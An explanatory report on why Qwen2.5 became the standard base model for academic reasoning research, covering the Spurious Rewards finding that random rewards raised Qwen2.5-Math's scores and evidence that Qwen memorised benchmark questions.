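# Qwen2.5 as the Default Base Model for Academic Reasoning Research under Lin Junyang

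## How Qwen2.5 became the standard starting point

Qwen2.5 is a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and train them further, but Alibaba has not released the training text. Through 2025, academic groups that wanted to teach a language model to reason (in practice, mostly to work through competition mathematics step by step) usually started with a Qwen2.5 model. This choice mattered because other researchers found that some celebrated training methods improved Qwen2.5 but did little for other models, and that even random rewards could raise Qwen's scores. Researchers have since disagreed about why.

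Lin Junyang was the Qwen team's technical lead throughout this period. *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* (Dina, 2026) reports that Lin took a degree in English literature and a master's in linguistics from Peking University, then joined Alibaba's research academy in 2019. Alibaba made Lin technical lead at the end of 2022, according to *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Lin ran the open releases and was the team's public face. The same article credits a colleague, Liu Dayiheng, with leading development of the language models themselves.

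### The models

The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven model sizes: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, where B stands for billion parameters. Each size comes as a base model, which has only been pretrained on text, and an instruct model, which has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Five sizes carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the models and use them commercially. The 3B model has a research licence and the 72B model has Alibaba's own.

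The team pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. It added the data it had gathered for its specialised mathematics and coding models, plus text generated by earlier Qwen models.

Those specialised mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math, came out in the same month in sizes of 1.5B, 7B and 72B. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that they continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 base models on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical material from web pages, books, code, exam questions, and question-and-answer pairs generated by other Qwen models. Lin is one of the paper's three corresponding authors.

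Calling Qwen2.5-Math-7B a "base model" is slightly misleading. It had no instruction training, but its pretraining text was full of worked solutions. Researchers later disputed whether that text also contained the test questions. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the model scored 55.4% with four examples in its prompt. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the obvious alternative at that size, scored 20.3%, and Llama-3.1-405B, more than fifty times larger, scored 53.8%.

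### Two ways to make a reasoning model

A group with a downloaded model and a modest budget had two main options in early 2025.

The simpler option is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers collect questions with worked answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of an answer more probable given the text before it. When a stronger model wrote the answers, this is a form of distillation. The student model learns to imitate long solutions, including checking steps and abandoning bad approaches.

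The other option is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Nobody supplies worked solutions. The model writes several answers to a question, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the update makes the tokens of the successful answers more likely. Most of the studies in this dispute use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group:

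A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the answer's reward, and A, the "advantage", determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. If the model writes sixteen answers and four are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

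If all sixteen answers are wrong, or all sixteen are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Yang and colleagues allowed for this in their own reinforcement learning by sampling eight answers per question and keeping only the questions with two to five correct. RLVR therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time. SFT doesn't, because the student copies a solution even if it could never have found it. This difference explains much of Qwen's appeal for RLVR and much of the later trouble.

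### Three projects from January 2025

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did the most to spread the use of Qwen2.5. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is best known for R1, a very large reasoning model. DeepSeek also used R1 to write 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned six smaller models on them, using only SFT. Four started from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama. The scores below are percentages of problems solved on a single attempt, averaged over many attempts. AIME is an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year, and MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH.

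| Distilled model | Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 |

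Assuming $2 per GPU hour, DeepSeek's cost table lists $294,000 for R1, including $10,000 for creating SFT data. The table excludes the six distillation runs.

Before distillation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B on MATH by 35 points. After both models were trained on R1's solutions, the gap was under four points on MATH-500 and about five on AIME. The tests and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on 800,000 good examples can make up for most of a weak start in mathematics. Qwen was a convenient choice for distillation, but probably not a decisive one.

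DeepSeek also tried training without a teacher model, running reinforcement learning directly on the Qwen2.5-32B base model for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science questions. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, close to the 50.0% of QwQ-32B-Preview, Qwen's own reasoning model at the time. The distilled model from the same checkpoint scored 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is both cheaper and better for small models. It advised anyone testing reinforcement learning from scratch to use a sufficiently large model, because its early attempts with a 7B model had failed. Many academic researchers still used 7B models because they couldn't afford to train larger ones.

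Later readers might have taken another experiment in the paper as a hint. DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, from the previous generation. It explained that it chose this model because it predated OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, so its pretraining text could not have included o1-style reasoning. AIME accuracy reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the instruct version of the same model. DeepSeek evidently wanted to rule out the possibility that a base model had picked up its reasoning before the experiment began.

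The second project came from NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, whose post *Sky-T1* announced a reasoning model trained for under $450. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained it on answers generated by QwQ-32B-Preview. They discarded the wrong answers and used a small OpenAI model to tidy the format of the rest, which left 17,000 examples, including roughly 10,000 in mathematics and 5,000 in coding. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 and from 76.2% to 82.4% on MATH-500, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview on both. NovaSky had first tried 7B and 14B models, but these made only modest gains and produced a lot of repetitive output. At the end of the post, the team thanks Lin for feedback and support.

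In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a still smaller set of 1,000 examples. They gathered 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write the reasoning, and filtered for quality, difficulty and variety. The difficulty filter dropped any question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about seven GPU hours, which would cost roughly $20 at the rate NovaSky paid. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 92.6% on MATH-500.

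The researchers raised those scores to 56.7% and 93.0% by suppressing the stop signal when the model tried to stop thinking and appending the word "Wait". They presented this as a way to improve accuracy through longer thinking. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of the apparent scaling came instead from cutting the model off early, which made it do worse. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to two problems.

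The small size of that test also makes the two teams' reported improvements hard to compare. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, yet Muennighoff and colleagues list its AIME 2024 score as 26.7% and NovaSky lists it as 16.7%, a difference of three problems before any training.

Muennighoff and colleagues guessed that so little data was enough because Qwen2.5's pretraining had included large amounts of reasoning, and their thousand examples only activated an ability it already had. An automatic grader judged just 53.6% of the thousand worked answers correct, which fits this guess. The researchers had kept the wrong answers on purpose because they wanted the model to learn the manner of reasoning.

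Sky-T1 and s1 both fine-tuned an instruct model on examples, while the dispute covered in the rest of this report is mainly about RLVR and base models. A finding that RLVR behaves strangely on Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not by itself apply to either project, though the idea of "activating" abilities the model already has appears in both kinds of work.

### How RLVR settled on the 7B models

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by running reinforcement learning directly on a base model, without SFT. During training, its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write things like "wait" and recheck its work. Academic groups wanted to reproduce this, but R1-Zero has over 600 billion parameters, so they used smaller models.

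By March 2025, researchers reproducing DeepSeek-R1's training on smaller models nearly always used Qwen. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) notes that most reproductions had focused on Qwen2.5, and warns that its base models might not be representative because they already followed instructions well and reflected on their own answers. The researchers ran the same kind of training on ten base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, and saw different patterns of learning in different models. Even so, more than half of the ten were Qwen2.5 models.

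The warning had little effect. A month later, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported its main results on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B. It also covered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and several more Qwen2.5 derivatives. In October, *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) studied only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and acknowledged in its limitations section that its conclusions might not carry over to other model families.

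*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how lopsided the stock of trained models had become. Its table of the public RLVR checkpoints used in the paper has nine entries, and eight descend from Qwen. Three are the widely reused projects SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and PRIME, listed on Qwen2.5. Three more are listed under "DeepSeek" but start from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Two use the newer Qwen3, and the remaining entry is a Mistral model. A researcher who tests an idea on "Qwen and DeepSeek" models at this scale may therefore be testing it only on models derived from Qwen.

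### Why researchers chose it

The first reason was the range of model sizes. Llama 3.1 came only in 8B, 70B and 405B, whereas Qwen2.5 included 14B and 32B models, sizes the Qwen team described as cost-effective and under-represented among open models. These mid-sized models suited Sky-T1 and s1 because NovaSky had found smaller models disappointing and a 70B model would have cost much more. The 1.5B and 7B models suited groups with a few GPUs, and the range of sizes in one family let them check whether an effect grew or faded with scale.

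Mathematical strength mattered especially for RLVR. A base model that gets half of the MATH problems right produces groups that mix right and wrong answers, and GRPO learns from these mixed groups. Recent work still shows the difference. *DataFlex-RL* (2026), a platform for comparing ways to select RLVR training data, reports an average score of 37.3 for Qwen2.5-3B after ordinary training and 13.2 for Llama-3.2-3B. An experimenter choosing between the two would pick the model whose scores respond to training.

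Qwen's licence and software support both saved researchers work. In the talk *The Future of Qwen*, Lin (2025) told developers that the team used Apache 2.0 for most models so that nobody had to ask permission. Lin added that the team published compressed versions in several formats and that most third-party tools now supported Qwen. NovaSky trained Sky-T1 with an off-the-shelf program, Llama-Factory.

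After a few months, easy comparison with earlier work became another reason to use Qwen2.5, and it probably outweighed the others. Dozens of groups had published scores from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so researchers who tested a new training method on that model could compare their results directly with those scores, instead of paying to rerun every competing method on another model.

The Qwen team did not quite plan this. At AGI-Next, a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin explained how the small models came about; ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated his remarks. In 2023 the team was using a 1.8B model internally because it lacked the resources to run every pretraining experiment at 7B. A junior colleague suggested releasing it. Lin did not see the point, since the model was "almost unusable". The colleague replied that many master's and PhD students lacked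 the computing power to experiment on a 7B model, and that a 1.8B one would let a lot of them graduate on time. Lin called this "a really good original motivation". The 3B to 4B sizes had a more commercial origin, as phone manufacturers had asked for them.

So Lin did mean, at least from then on, to make models that students could afford, although the story concerns a model from the year before Qwen2.5 and the idea was someone else's. Lin also courted researchers by helping NovaSky and giving an invited talk on Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math (Lin, 2025) to an open-science workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. But the story does not explain why a 7B mathematics model became the standard test bed for RLVR. That owed more to DeepSeek's choice of student models, the team's heavy investment in mathematical data, and researchers copying one another's set-ups. The disappointing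 release of Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 also sent developers looking for other open models, according to *So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen*. The article quotes Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, who says scientists use Qwen "because it's the best open-weight model".

### How far the habit spread, and where it stands in 2026

Good counts of reasoning papers by starting model are hard to find, and the broader figures measure different things. The Konwinski article puts the number of papers using Qwen at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, in the hundreds. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) cites a narrower count by the magazine WIRED, which found Qwen in more than 60 NeurIPS papers with American authors. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), an automated count of mentions in preprints across AI research,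 ranks Llama first in every full quarter. Qwen was second in the second quarter of 2026, mentioned in 1.52% of papers. Qwen2.5 is dominant in reasoning research specifically, and the best evidence for this comes from the reasoning papers' own descriptions of their work.

The lead is clearer among developers. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks downloads of open models and finds that Chinese models had overtaken American ones by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million downloads by March 2026. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes most of the Chinese total to Qwen. TechBriefly's *Alibaba's Qwen 3 surpasses 600 million downloads* (2025) puts Qwen's share of newly built language models above 40%, compared with 15% for Meta's, but gives little detail on the method. Alibaba's own figures from September 2026 are 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derived models,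 according to 凤凰网. These totals cover every Qwen generation and every kind of use, from chatbots to phone software.

Lin announced his departure on 4 March 2026, during a reorganisation that would have split up a team he wanted to keep together. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) relays a report that several senior colleagues also resigned. In August Lin launched Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that builds AI agents, with backing from Tencent, two large venture-capital firms and a fund that the Shanghai government finances.

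By then Qwen2.5 was an old model. Qwen3 had appeared in 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, again in many sizes, and Qwen4 was in training by September. Some reasoning research has moved to the newer models. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its main experiments on Qwen3 and puts Qwen2.5-32B in an appendix. There, on one set of test tasks, Qwen2.5 began at nearly 40% success and Qwen3 at under 10%, apparently because Qwen3's long stretches of thinking hurt its performance. GRPO also behaved differently on the two, which shows that changing models even within the Qwen family can change what a method appears to do. Qwen3's answers quickly lost their variety, leaving the algorithm few contrasts to learn from, while Qwen2.5's answers stayed varied.

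Many groups still start from Qwen2.5. *BV-Blend* (2026), a June paper on stabilising RLVR, uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B for its main experiments and a Llama model only as a robustness check. *DataFlex-RL*, from September, ran its central comparison on the Qwen2.5-7B base model with twelve repetitions, and used three for every other model. Two years after its release, Qwen2.5 has competition as a starting point, mostly from its own successors, but it is still the model researchers are likely to use when comparing a new RLVR method with older ones.

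## The Spurious Rewards experiments

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues, a group led from the University of Washington, reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly at mathematics even when its training rewards had nothing to do with getting the right answer. To find out how little supervision RLVR needs, they replaced the usual answer check with steadily worse ones. They call a reward spurious if it carries little, no or misleading information about whether an answer is right. They revised the paper in February 2026, and it appeared that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

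### Five rewards

Every run used GRPO on questions from the same public collection, with sixteen answers per question. One run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the group trained ten models this way. The runs differed in what earned an answer a reward of 1 instead of 0:

- Correct answer: the final answer matches the known one. This is ordinary RLVR.
- Majority vote: the final answer matches the one the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts, whether or not that was right.
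- Format: the response contains a filled-in answer box, which Qwen's standard prompt asks for. The contents of the box don't matter.
- Random: a coin flip comes up heads.
- Incorrect: the final answer matches a wrong one. The researchers kept only the training questions on which the majority vote was wrong, and used those wrong answers as labels.

The table shows the change in MATH-500 score, in percentage points, after 300 training steps. If a reward has a range, its result lies within that range.

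| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (from 49.4%) | OLMo2-7B (from 9.0%) | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct (from 36.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +15.5 | about +7 |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | −6.4 to +0.4 | about +7 |
| Incorrect | +24.1 | −6.4 to +0.4 | −11.5 to −2.1 |
| Random | +21.4 | −6.4 to +0.4 | −6.4 |
| Format | +13.8 | −6.4 to +0.4 | −11.5 to −2.1 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain that rewarding correct answers did. OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, improved only with rewards for correct answers, which rules out the possibility that the training set-up didn't work on OLMo. Llama learned from majority votes about as well as from correct answers, presumably because its most common answer was often right, but it got worse with the other three rewards.

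The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which lacks the extra mathematical pretraining, also gained from every reward except possibly the random one. Smaller models benefited less from random rewards. The strange results occurred mainly in the base models. Two Qwen instruct models barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers, probably because Alibaba had already trained them with reinforcement learning.

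The spurious rewards helped much less on newer questions. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points when rewarded for correct answers and about 10 each from format, incorrect and random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The researchers warn that differences below about two points are not meaningful because the tests are so small. They suggest that the 2025 questions were less like Qwen's pretraining text, so the model had less existing knowledge to use. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the older tests.

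### Code reasoning

To find out what set Qwen apart, the researchers looked at how it answered MATH-500 before any of this training. In 65.0% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and predicted its output without being able to run code. They call this code reasoning. For instance, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a program, gave its output as 10.816653826391969, and then worked out the exact answer, 3√13.

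The predictions weren't always right. Asked to convert 999 to base six, the model wrote a conversion program and predicted 4323 instead of 4343. For 1000, it wrote much the same program and got the answer right. But when the researchers reworded the question to ask about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model stopped writing code. They conjectured that its pretraining text contained many questions phrased like those in the tests, with worked solutions that included code.

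Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right in 60.9% of its answers that used code and 28.0% of those that didn't. (A table in the paper's first version gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) During training, code use rose to about 90% within 15 steps under most rewards. It rose more slowly under random rewards, eventually reaching 95.6%.

When the model was rewarded for correct answers, its use of code rose sharply at first and then fell as it got better at solving problems in ordinary prose. By step 150 it used code on 237 of the 500 test problems, down from 325 at the start. Under format rewards it used code on 466.

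The researchers then sorted the test problems by whether the model had used Python code before and after training. Problems on which it switched from prose to code supplied 58.3% of the gain, averaged across rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the share was 78.7%. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its prose answers. Problems on which it switched from code to prose supplied 93.9% of its gain. Training helped when it moved a model towards the approach it was already better at, whether that was code or prose.

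All of this is correlation, and code might simply turn up on easier problems. The group therefore tried to change code use directly. They forced each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", with no training at all:

| Model | Normal prompt | Forced Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |

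A single forced sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, most of what it gained from 300 steps of training with random rewards. Another run rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps the model used code more than 99% of the time, and its score rose at least as much as it had with the forced sentence.

The results were less clear when the researchers withheld the original rewards from any answer containing the word "Python". Format rewards then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the researchers had predicted. But incorrect rewards still worked just as well on MATH-500, though less well on the harder tests, and rewarding correct answers still produced gains, so something besides code must have contributed.

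Reduced repetition may explain some of the remaining gains. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, and rewarding answers just for avoiding repetition also raised their scores. Shao and colleagues therefore call code reasoning a case study, not a complete explanation. They have good evidence that it accounts for a large part of the effect in these models, but much weaker evidence about what accounts for the rest.

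### How random rewards can change a model

The gains from rewarding incorrect answers are fairly easy to explain. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so matching one usually takes mostly sound reasoning, and the model must at least finish with an answer that the checker can read. Neither explanation applies to random rewards, which don't depend on the model's response.

The slides on *Spurious Rewards* reject the idea that coin-flip rewards favour code because most of Qwen's answers contain it. Coin flips do reward code more often than prose, but they also penalise it more often, and under GRPO the two effects cancel.

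Suppose the model writes four answers to a question. Answers 1, 2 and 3 use code and answer 4 doesn't. The coin gives a reward of 1 to answers 1 and 4, and 0 to answers 2 and 3. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are:

- Answer 1 (code): (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1
- Answer 2 (code): (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1
- Answer 3 (code): (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1
- Answer 4 (prose): (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1

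The advantages always add up to zero because GRPO subtracts the mean. This draw favours prose, but the opposite draw, in which answers 2 and 3 get the reward, is equally likely and reverses every sign. Over many draws, each answer's average advantage is zero, so the rewards don't favour code over prose. The same is true with a biased coin, because the advantages still add up to zero and every answer still has the same chance of a reward.

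Each update still moves the model, but in a random direction. These updates alone should make accuracy rise and fall with no trend. The group attributes the upward trend to clipping.

GRPO generates a batch of answers and then, in this set-up, makes eight updates from that batch. After the first update, the model's probabilities no longer match those it had when it wrote the answers. For each token, GRPO tracks the ratio

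R = (probability now) / (probability when the model wrote the answer)

and maximises the smaller of R × A and clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) × A, where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. The limits come from a setting of 0.2, meaning 20% either way. Once a token with a positive advantage has risen by more than 20%, further increases earn nothing, so the upward push stops. The same happens to the downward push on a token with a negative advantage that has fallen by more than 20%. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are balanced, which leaves three cases:

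| Token's probability so far | Push from a positive advantage | Push from a negative advantage | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by more than 20% | none | down | down |
| Within 20% | up | down | zero |
| Down by more than 20% | up | none | up |

Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back when it moves too far from its starting value, but it treats tokens unequally because the limits are proportional to that value. If a token starts at 0.5, clipping pushes it down above 0.6 and up below 0.4. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, and since no probability exceeds 1, clipping never pushes it down, but does push it up if it falls below 0.68. An unlikely token that starts at 0.02 has little room to grow, because clipping pushes it down once it passes 0.024.

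On this account, the model drifts towards whatever it was already likely to write. For Qwen2.5-Math that meant code, which was its better approach. Llama and OLMo2-7B wrote no code to begin with, so there was no useful habit for the drift to strengthen. However, the calculation applies to single tokens, and extending it to code reasoning, which runs through whole answers, requires a further assumption. The first version of Spurious Rewards labelled the whole account a conjecture.

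In Spurious Rewards, random rewards given with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001 all eventually raised the MATH-500 score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about one in sixty groups of sixteen answers contains a rewarded answer. A probability of zero changed nothing, which follows from the formula. The average probability of the tokens the model wrote also rose during training with clipping on, but stayed roughly flat with clipping off.

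Spurious Rewards tested the role of clipping more directly by training without it. On average the gains vanished, but neither of the two methods used cleanly isolates the effect of clipping. When clipping was deleted from the code, results varied wildly between repeated runs, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. The other method changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which keeps R at exactly 1, so clipping had no effect. These runs were stable and showed no improvement, but they also involved an eighth as many updates.

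Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their first abstract. In the revised abstract, they proposed clipping as the explanation, which *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes.

If random rewards amplify existing habits, they should be able to help models other than Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in OLMo-2. They took checkpoints from different stages of the model's development and trained them on synthetic arithmetic. Random rewards did little for checkpoints from ordinary pretraining, but they produced large gains in some runs that started from mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen and task-focused text.

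Mao and colleagues then took one checkpoint from each side of this switch and trained each sixteen times on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. So what a model had already learned affected its gains, even when the training signal was the same. This fits Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra mathematical pretraining. But the finished OLMo2-7B had also gone through mid-training, and it gained nothing from random rewards on MATH-500, so the effect must also depend on the task.

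### Retesting two earlier methods

Other groups might have mistaken this effect for the success of their own methods, so Shao and colleagues retested two methods that need very little supervision. Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, trains a model on the test questions without their answers, using the model's current majority vote as the label. One-example RL trains a model repeatedly on a single question with its correct answer. Yiping Wang, first author of the one-example paper, also co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*.

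Both methods matched training on correct answers for Qwen models but mostly produced no gain for Llama and OLMo. In the group's main comparison, one-example RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, compared with 21.4 points for rewards assigned at random.

The retests probably understate how well the two methods can do on other models. The group kept TTRL's original settings and did little to tune them for new models. For the other method, they used the same single example for every model, although the original paper had suggested that different models might need different ones, and they left out a term that encourages varied answers. Omitting that term may have mattered a good deal, since their version brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8% on MATH-500, while the original team's released model scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. A method's failure on Llama in these retests is a reason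 to doubt that it carries over easily, but doesn't prove that it can't work there.

"Spurious Rewards" recommends testing new RLVR methods on several model families and running random or format rewards as controls. This advice follows from the comparison with coin-flip rewards as much as from the failures on Llama. The controls are easier to add than more model families and arguably more useful, because a group that can only train Qwen2.5-Math-7B can still check whether its method outperforms random rewards.

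### Does RLVR teach anything new?

Several groups had already suggested that RLVR, at the scale academics can afford, brings out abilities a model acquired in pretraining and adds no new ones. Muennighoff and colleagues had made a similar guess about fine-tuning on a thousand examples. Random rewards are unusually strong evidence for this idea because they contain no information about mathematics. An improvement from training on one correct example or a set of noisy labels might come from the correct information they contain, but an improvement from random rewards has to come from what the model already knew, perhaps helped by the prompts and questions.

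Training on correct answers still gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B its largest gain on MATH-500 and a clear lead on AIME 2025, and it was the only training that helped OLMo2-7B. It also improved Qwen's prose solutions while the model's use of code declined, which *Spurious Rewards* interprets as a sign that the model was learning something real. The paper's revised abstract claims only that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

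Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, thinks that whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new behaviour also depends on how much computing power the training uses. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, published with the paper's first release in May 2025, Lambert guessed that OpenAI had spent 1–3% of o1's total computing power on training after pretraining, and 10–30% for its successor o3. He expected reinforcement learning on that scale to teach models new behaviour. An experiment that runs for a day on eight GPUs is too small to settle the question.

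## Had Qwen2.5 memorised the tests?

Random rewards might have raised Qwen2.5's scores because the model had already seen the tests. MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, has been public since 2021, and sites such as GitHub host its questions and solutions. If Qwen2.5's pretraining text included these, which researchers call contamination, training with random rewards may have done little more than get the model to write down answers it remembered. A group led from Fudan University made this argument in July 2025 in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

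### The truncated-question test

The Fudan researchers cut test questions off partway through and had models continue the text. A model that was not trained on a question can only guess the rest.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received the first 40% of a MATH-500 question: "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued with the original wording, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect n-th power?", and reached the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B instead turned the fragment into a question about divisors and answered 16.

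The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. The models generated their most likely continuation, without a chat template (the fixed markup put around a question for a conversational model). AMC is the contest that leads to the AIME.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
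| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5's release, and the Qwen models did no better than Llama on either. So Qwen isn't just unusually good at guessing how a mathematics question ends. But not every old test leaked. Each Qwen model completed only one of the 272 questions in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

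The researchers also counted correct answers to the truncated questions. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 72.2% when given the whole question. Llama3.1-8B managed 2.4%, but it's a poor comparison because it got only 1.6% right in this set-up even with complete questions. Llama's instruct version is a fairer comparison, and its score fell from 43.6% with complete questions to 15.0% with truncated ones. Some answers must be guessable from a fragment, or else a few of the questions were in Llama's training data too, but Qwen's lead is far too large to be explained by guessing.

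The two AIME years differ even more clearly. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got four of the 30 problems right when given the full text, and also four when given only the first 40% of each. On AIME 2025, it got five right with the full text, one with 80% and none with less. These are small numbers, but it's hard to see how a model could answer four competition problems from less than half their text without having memorised them.

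This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained many of the questions. It is weaker evidence about the answers, since a model can recall a question and then work out the answer. The Fudan group notes that Qwen often followed a recalled question with a coherent solution, sometimes including Python code, and infers that the training text had solutions next to the questions. That seems likely, although Qwen writes similar solutions for new questions too.

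Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also used truncated questions in their audit, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and recommend treating contaminated tests as probes of memorisation instead of evidence of reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that contamination is a valid concern, but argues that a model can also be good at a task without having seen the test. Its example is a set of made-up operations from the logic benchmark KOR-Bench, where Qwen2.5-7B was strong at the task even though it couldn't complete any of the truncated questions.

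### RandomCalculation

Qwen's memory of the test questions might not have caused its gains from random rewards. To find out, the Fudan group needed mathematics that no model could have seen, so they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems and called the result RandomCalculation.

The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It joins these at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using between one and 20 operations, and produces 1,000 problems of each length. One five-step problem is:

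45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is 8586.00036544592. A model hardly ever gets every decimal place right, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost always be zero and the model would have little to learn from. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b is the true one, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

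where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the error relative to the size of the answer. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998. An answer of 8500 incurs the full absolute penalty but almost no relative penalty, so it earns about 0.495.

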